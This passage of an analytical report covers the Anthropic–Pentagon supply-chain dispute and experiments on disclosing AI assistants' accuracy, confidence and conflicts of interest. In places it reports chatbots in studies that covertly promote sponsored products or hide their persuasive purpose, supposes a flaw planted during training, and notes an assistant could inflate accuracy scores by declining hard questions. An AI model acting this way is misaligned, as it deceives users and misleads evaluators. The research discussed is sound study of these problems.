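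The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable but could easily be applied too broadly. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both remarks apply to every language model. If unpredictability and a contract dispute are enough for a designation, the government could exclude almost any AI company that rejected its terms.

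Neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to buy from someone else, and the California court explicitly affirmed it. That court objected to measures that went much further, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The rulings can coexist, at least for now. The government told the appeals court that the designations are "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The California ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided its case.

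On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

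### How other buyers reacted

Other agencies began dropping Claude within hours of the president's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. One agency after another said at the time that it was carrying out the president's order, though in court they described the changes as routine "IT housekeeping". None of them appears to have compared Claude's answers with another model's, so employees who found it missing from their approved assistants learned nothing about the quality of its advice. Lin suspended the order and the designation before her in late March, and made that relief permanent in August.

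The supply chain risk label also affected customers it didn't legally cover. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software for a military system (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). But one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it.

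Those customers were worried about losing government business and had no new evidence that Claude's answers were worse. That worry is a good reason for a contractor to switch, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants tax advice. It grew after the appeals ruling. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The full title of CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also mentions the uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

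It is harder to tell whether the public switched assistants over the dispute. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in February and Zou surveyed them in June, but their samples differ too much to show a change. Even a clear rise or fall in use would be hard to interpret, because some people may have admired Anthropic's refusal while others agreed with the president, and the publicity alone could have attracted new users.

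### Country of origin

Federal buyers also consider where a model comes from. The April memo makes it policy to buy American AI as far as the law allows. Under the December memo, an agency may ask a vendor whether any training took place abroad and, if so, in which country.

Private companies care less about this. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Record summarised it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a tool for programmers.

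A company has fairly good reasons for choosing a model if it goes by cost, ease of customisation and performance on the company's own work, because it can check all three. Someone who picks a chatbot because it is famous has checked much less.

The chairs argue that the trend is a security risk and that removing Chinese models later would take years. They recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A single organisation may need less time than they estimate, since the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing a model across thousands of companies that have built products on it could well take longer.

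A model's nationality is weak evidence of whether its answers are right, but better evidence of which government could pressure its developer. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers reduces the risk of spying, because its data doesn't have to go to the developer. Someone could still have planted a flaw during training, though, and a test of 1,000 prompts could miss it in a Chinese model as easily as in Claude. The case for caution is stronger with a Chinese model than it was against Anthropic, because a foreign government might want such a flaw.

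The December memo doesn't require agencies to collect its four documents for a model they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although they should still look into the model before using it. Unless another rule prevented it, an agency could therefore download a free Chinese model with less paperwork than it would need to buy an American one.

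## Telling people how good an AI is: what disclosure changes

A government agency can require a vendor to hand over documents before signing a contract, but someone choosing a chatbot depends on what its maker or an outside tester decides to publish. If people can't judge an AI's advice for themselves, telling them how often it is right should help. Experiments give this idea some support, though few of them let people choose between advisors.

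### Telling people the accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 Americans each read five transcripts of a 1950s television show, *To Tell the Truth*. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own guess or switch. They could earn $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

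The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which picked the right person in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected sets of five transcripts to create an inferior AI with one correct guess, an average AI with two, and a superior AI with three. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers assigned each participant one of these AIs, so participants could decide whether to take its advice but not which AI to consult. About half of the participants were told how many of their AI's five guesses were correct.

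| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

When participants didn't know their AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whichever AI they had. On average, they expected it to be right on three out of five transcripts. Knowing the true accuracy made them more cautious with the two AIs that were less accurate than that, and made no detectable difference with the one that matched it.

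If people assume that an AI with no published accuracy is right 60% of the time, a company whose AI is right 40% of the time has a reason not to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure will therefore come mostly from companies with good results, unless customers learn to treat silence as a bad sign.

The benefit of disclosure is less certain than the paper suggests. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that it kept the inferior AI from making people worse at spotting lies. But the two groups with that AI finished almost equally accurate, at 26% with the figure hidden and 25% with it shown. The group that saw the figure had started lower, at about 25% compared with 31%. The researchers assigned people at random, so that gap was presumably luck. The result for the average AI is somewhat better evidence, because people who saw the figure finished at 44% and the others at 38%, after starting only about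 two points apart.

The disclosure was also better than any real label could be, because it described the exact guesses that participants were about to see. An accuracy score for the translator's assistant would be based on other people's tax questions, and perhaps on an older version of the model. Even with this disclosure, participants switched to the inferior AI's guess on 14% of the transcripts, knowing that four of its five guesses were wrong.

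### Stated accuracy against experience

An older set of experiments tested what people do when a published figure conflicts with their own experience. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 people predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants nothing about its accuracy and told the others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.

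Over the first 20 predictions, people followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Then they learned that it had been right on 80% of those 20. After that, the stated accuracy still affected how often people switched to the model's answer, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6%.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% made no detectable difference once participants had seen the model get only 55% right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, 50% against 90%, and the stated accuracy still made a difference after participants saw the same poor performance.

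People had good reason to give the stated figure some weight. A model that is right on 16 of 20 predictions could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The stated figures came from tests on 500 speed daters, so their margins of error were less than 5 points. If the test resembled the new task, it was much better evidence than 20 predictions. But buyers often can't tell whether a test resembles their own task, and Epic's first sepsis model performed worse at Michigan than Epic had reported.

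An economic model by Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, describes how better information should change people's opinion of AI. Suppose someone sees two equally good-looking answers, one from a human and one from an AI. Her ratings of them will differ by

gap = [*τ*₀ / (*τ*₀ + *τ*₁)] × (expected human ability − expected AI ability) + dislike of AI

Here *τ*₀ is the precision of her expectations and *τ*₁ the precision of what she can see of the answer's quality. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is higher when she is more certain. If she expects humans to score 10 points higher, the gap falls to 5 points when the evidence is as precise as her expectations, and to 1 point when it is nine times as precise. Disclosure can therefore correct a mistaken belief about AI, but it can't remove a dislike of machines. A dislike worth 3 points stays at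 3 points however good the evidence is.

Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in Britain, who earned 50p each time they correctly judged whether an answer to an economics question was right. She varied the precision of the evidence by using some questions with clear mathematical answers and others that required judgment. She disclosed no accuracy figures. Participants rated answers about the same whether they thought economists or chatbots had supplied them. Because there was no bias to reduce, the experiment couldn't test whether precise information reduces it.

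### Ratings at the moment of choice

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 British participants to choose between two language models with the same invented name. One had five stars out of five for performance and the other had three. When the stars were the only difference, 95% picked the five-star model. A second group also saw energy labels like the EU's labels for household appliances, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model. In that group, 39% picked the three-star model.

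A simple rating can have a very large effect if people see it while choosing. The effect would surely be smaller for people who already have a favourite brand and a year of conversations stored in one assistant. The participants also had little idea what the stars measured, since the only explanation on screen was a date and the words "text generation".

Both models were GPT-4o mini, but people who picked the three-star version were less satisfied with it. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, compared with 6 for people who picked the five-star version. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. But participants chose their own model, so the difference may also be because people who care about energy use are harder to please. If ratings do influence how good an assistant seems, users' satisfaction can't serve as an independent check on the ratings.

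People who choose models professionally can also give a score too much weight. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes interviews with Dutch government staff who struggled to connect benchmark scores with their own work. But they said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model, even if another did about as well in practice and suited their other requirements better. The researchers designed a leaderboard that uses categories instead of numbers. Categories hide trivial differences between models, unless two nearly equal models fall on either side of a boundary.

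People may also overlook whether a score applies to them. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Participants relied mainly on the amount of training data, the source of the model and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant.

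Separate scores for each task would make it easier for people to judge which results are relevant to them. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), people used a leaderboard that they could break down by subject. One person noticed that smaller models sometimes beat the flagship ones on particular tasks. Another, who wanted a model to teach mathematics, kept the school-level topics and left out the advanced ones.

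Separate scores for each subject are less precise because each rests on fewer questions. If a model gets 80% on a 200-question test, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. If the test divides evenly into ten subjects, the margin for an 80% score in one subject is about 17.5 points. Without error margins beside the scores, users would often pick a model that scored higher by chance on 20 questions.

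People's trust in an AI at one task also depends partly on how well it does at others. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, and could delegate either prediction to an AI. They had a good rule of thumb for one crop but not for the other. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated fewer predictions about the easier one, although the AI was still excellent at those. They learned about the errors from experience, so a table of scores might affect people differently. But a low score for poetry could conceivably put someone off using an assistant for tax advice, even if it is very good at tax.

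### Certificates and proofs

An expert's certificate could spare people from interpreting scores. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated advisor. They told one group nothing about the advisor's quality, another that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed the advisor would take their preferences into account.

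A proof of this kind is stronger than a test because it could establish that the advisor will recommend a low-risk portfolio to every customer who wants to avoid risk, not just in the limited number of cases tested. Yet neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the proof, but the researchers present this difference only as descriptive.

Participants then learned whether their imaginary investment had succeeded, and this changed their trust substantially. One good or bad result is weak evidence about an advisor. The proof was better evidence, but only that the advisor respected a customer's attitude to risk, and such an advisor can still choose poor investments. Participants may have sensibly cared more about returns, or may not have understood what the proof guaranteed.

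Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisors called certification very important. But what people say they want from an advisor may not influence them. Other experiments on labels have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one explanation, which is that labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy and add little when they already trust or distrust it strongly.

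### Confidence displays and sources

An assistant could also disclose the uncertainty of each answer. Users see this only after choosing the assistant, but it could help them decide whether to keep using it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words.

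No display reliably made people more accurate. The shading made them agree with the AI more often. The two kinds of score made them less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw a score for each step also checked less themselves, such as by searching the web, perhaps because they took the scores as a substitute. With only about 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

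A confidence display is also only as reliable as the scores it shows. Villavicencio and colleagues got their scores by asking the model how confident it was in its answers and reasoning steps. They didn't select answers with reliable scores, because models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) points to a similar problem, as its title indicates.

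Giving people sources looks more promising than giving them explanations. Research summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly called the underlying documents the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. If the translator's assistant links to the tax authority's page on home offices, she may be able to settle her question without knowing which assistant is best.

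But sources only help if people read them and act on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but the study didn't detect a drop in how much they relied on the AI. The researchers suggest that some were short of time.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about sycophancy and got a similar result. One reason they suggest is that people accept that a bias exists but doubt that it applies to them. A general warning that AI can make mistakes could fail for the same reason.

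### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the week before the requirement took effect. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

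A third group saw the same label and also the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would promote, the method it would use and a command to hide its purpose. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable.

People who were less persuaded didn't necessarily judge better. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence, so some people may have discounted good arguments. Such a disclosure also works only if the company is honest about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit.

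A more ordinary commercial disclosure had a smaller effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books had been secretly designated "sponsored". The table shows how often they chose a sponsored book.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
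|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books while hiding its purpose | 40.7% |

Active promotion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points, and the warning and labels lowered it by less than 6 points. That reduction could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for one about twice as large.

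The two disclosures differed in ways that might explain the results. "Sponsored" is a familiar word on shopping sites, while an order to conceal a purpose is more alarming. Participants may also have lost little by taking a sponsored book, because the researchers picked those books at random and they were no worse than the rest. With financial advice, however, a product that pays the advisor more may well be worse for the client.

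Users are unlikely to notice the bias without a disclosure. Only 22% of people reported any steering when the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, and 15% did when it hid its purpose.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. Cain and colleagues found that human advisors exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could not adjust its advice in this way, because its software had no information about which disclosure people saw. But if the law required a label, a company could respond by instructing its chatbot to argue harder.

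### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Disclosure has a much longer history in older markets. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene grade (A, B or C) in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. California Healthline's *Hospitalizations From Food-Borne Illnesses Decline in Los Angeles County* reports 382 such hospitalizations in 1997 and 280 in 2000. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that mandatory disclosure has generally failed, treat restaurant grades as an exception, according to *Fudging the Nudge*.

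The restaurant hygiene grades had advantages that most AI disclosures lack. Customers saw the card on their way in, didn't need to know anything about inspections, and could easily choose another restaurant. Jin and Leslie also found that customers switching to cleaner restaurants explained only part of the health benefit, which suggests that restaurants became cleaner. Disclosure can therefore help people who never read it. For example, if a company makes its assistant less sycophantic because a published sycophancy rate would embarrass it, all the assistant's users benefit.

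However, the health benefit is now in doubt. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more hospital data and new data on reported illnesses, and found that the original estimate of a 20% fall in hospitalisations didn't hold up. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. If the outbreak raised hospitalisations shortly before grading began, hospitalisations would have fallen afterwards even without grading.

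In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospitalisations fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. That weakens their case considerably, because nearby counties are the most natural comparison. The grades might have improved hygiene in those counties too, for instance through restaurant chains, but that would make their effect hard to separate from a regional trend.

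Other public ratings have had smaller effects. Report cards on nursing homes made patients only slightly more likely to choose better-rated homes. Grades given to schools affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades varied partly at random. Leaderboards have the same weakness when luck decides which of two nearly equal models comes first.

Report cards on heart surgery seem to have done harm. Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the report cards reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people, 90 of whom have a 2% risk of dying and 10 a 20% risk. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the expected death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, even though the surgery is no better and the people who most need an operation may not get one. Report cards can adjust for patients' risk, but a surgeon can still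 see signs of danger that the statistics leave out.

An AI company could improve its assistant's accuracy score by having it decline hard questions. In a Stanford study of legal research tools, Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI left far more questions without a complete answer. A label that gave only the hallucination rate would have made the two look equally good. Accuracy scores should come with the share of questions that the assistant didn't answer.

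Leslie doubted that restaurant grades were a good model for everything. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might aim to meet the grading criteria even if those weren't the best ones for patients, and that one rating would not mean the same thing to every customer. This applies to AI too, since an assistant that is good at comforting people may be bad at telling them they are wrong.

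### Comparing the disclosures

AI companies publish many of their own test results in system cards, but they choose the tests, and someone picking a free app is unlikely to read a long technical document first. The federal labels for hospital models came closer to a standard format, but the rule behind them ends on 28 December.

The table compares seven kinds of information that companies or outside testers could give people. The last column covers whether each kind leads to better choices, a stricter standard than whether it changes what people do.

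| Disclosure | Seen at the moment of choice | Comparable | Checked by outsiders | Hard to game | Evidence that it improves choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rank | Only by those who look it up | Yes | Partly | No | Weak; ratings sway people strongly, even when the models are identical |
| Accuracy by task, with error margins | Rarely | Yes, if the questions are the same | Sometimes | Fairly, if the questions stay secret and refusals count | Moderate; stated accuracy changes reliance, with some sign of better decisions |
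| Results with real users | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Fairly | Indirect; exam scores predict users' results poorly |
| Calibration | No; confidence appears with the answer | In principle | By some researchers | Partly | Weak; confidence displays have not reliably improved accuracy |
| Sycophancy rate | No | Yes, with identical messages | By some researchers | Partly | Untested as a rate; warnings slightly reduce people's wish to return |
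| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes | Not easily | Rarely | No, without audits | Mixed; disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved persuasion, but "Sponsored" labels did little |
| Incident history | No | Poorly | Sometimes | No | None |

Disclosing an AI's accuracy by task has the best experimental support, though the experiments mostly measured how much people relied on a single AI. The accuracy figures would be most useful on the screen where people install or select an assistant, and they should cover the version people will get. Outsiders who test these systems need permission to publish their findings, which the contracts for some legal research tools may not give them.

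An assistant can be well calibrated and still unhelpful. If it is right 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. A calibration score should therefore come with a measure of how well the assistant separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The discrimination figures in the sepsis studies measured something similar.

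A sycophancy rate can mislead too, because an assistant that disagreed with everybody would have a rate of zero and give terrible advice. Naveed and Fain's method of describing each conflict from both sides could help testers detect such an assistant by counting how often it blames both people. The testers would also have to keep changing the conflicts, or companies could train their models on them.

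Incident histories are the hardest to compare. If one assistant has 100 million users and 20 known incidents, and another has 5 million users and two, the second has the shorter list but twice as many incidents per user. A company that investigates and publishes its failures, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, will also have a longer list than one that doesn't. A history is therefore more useful for learning what can go wrong with an assistant than for ranking it against others.

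Results with real users are the closest to what someone choosing a model wants to know, but they are slow and expensive to collect. By the time Bean and colleagues published their medical trial, the models in it were about two years old. A company that releases a new model every few months couldn't run such a trial for each one, but it could run a smaller trial on the kinds of question where a mistake would do the most harm.
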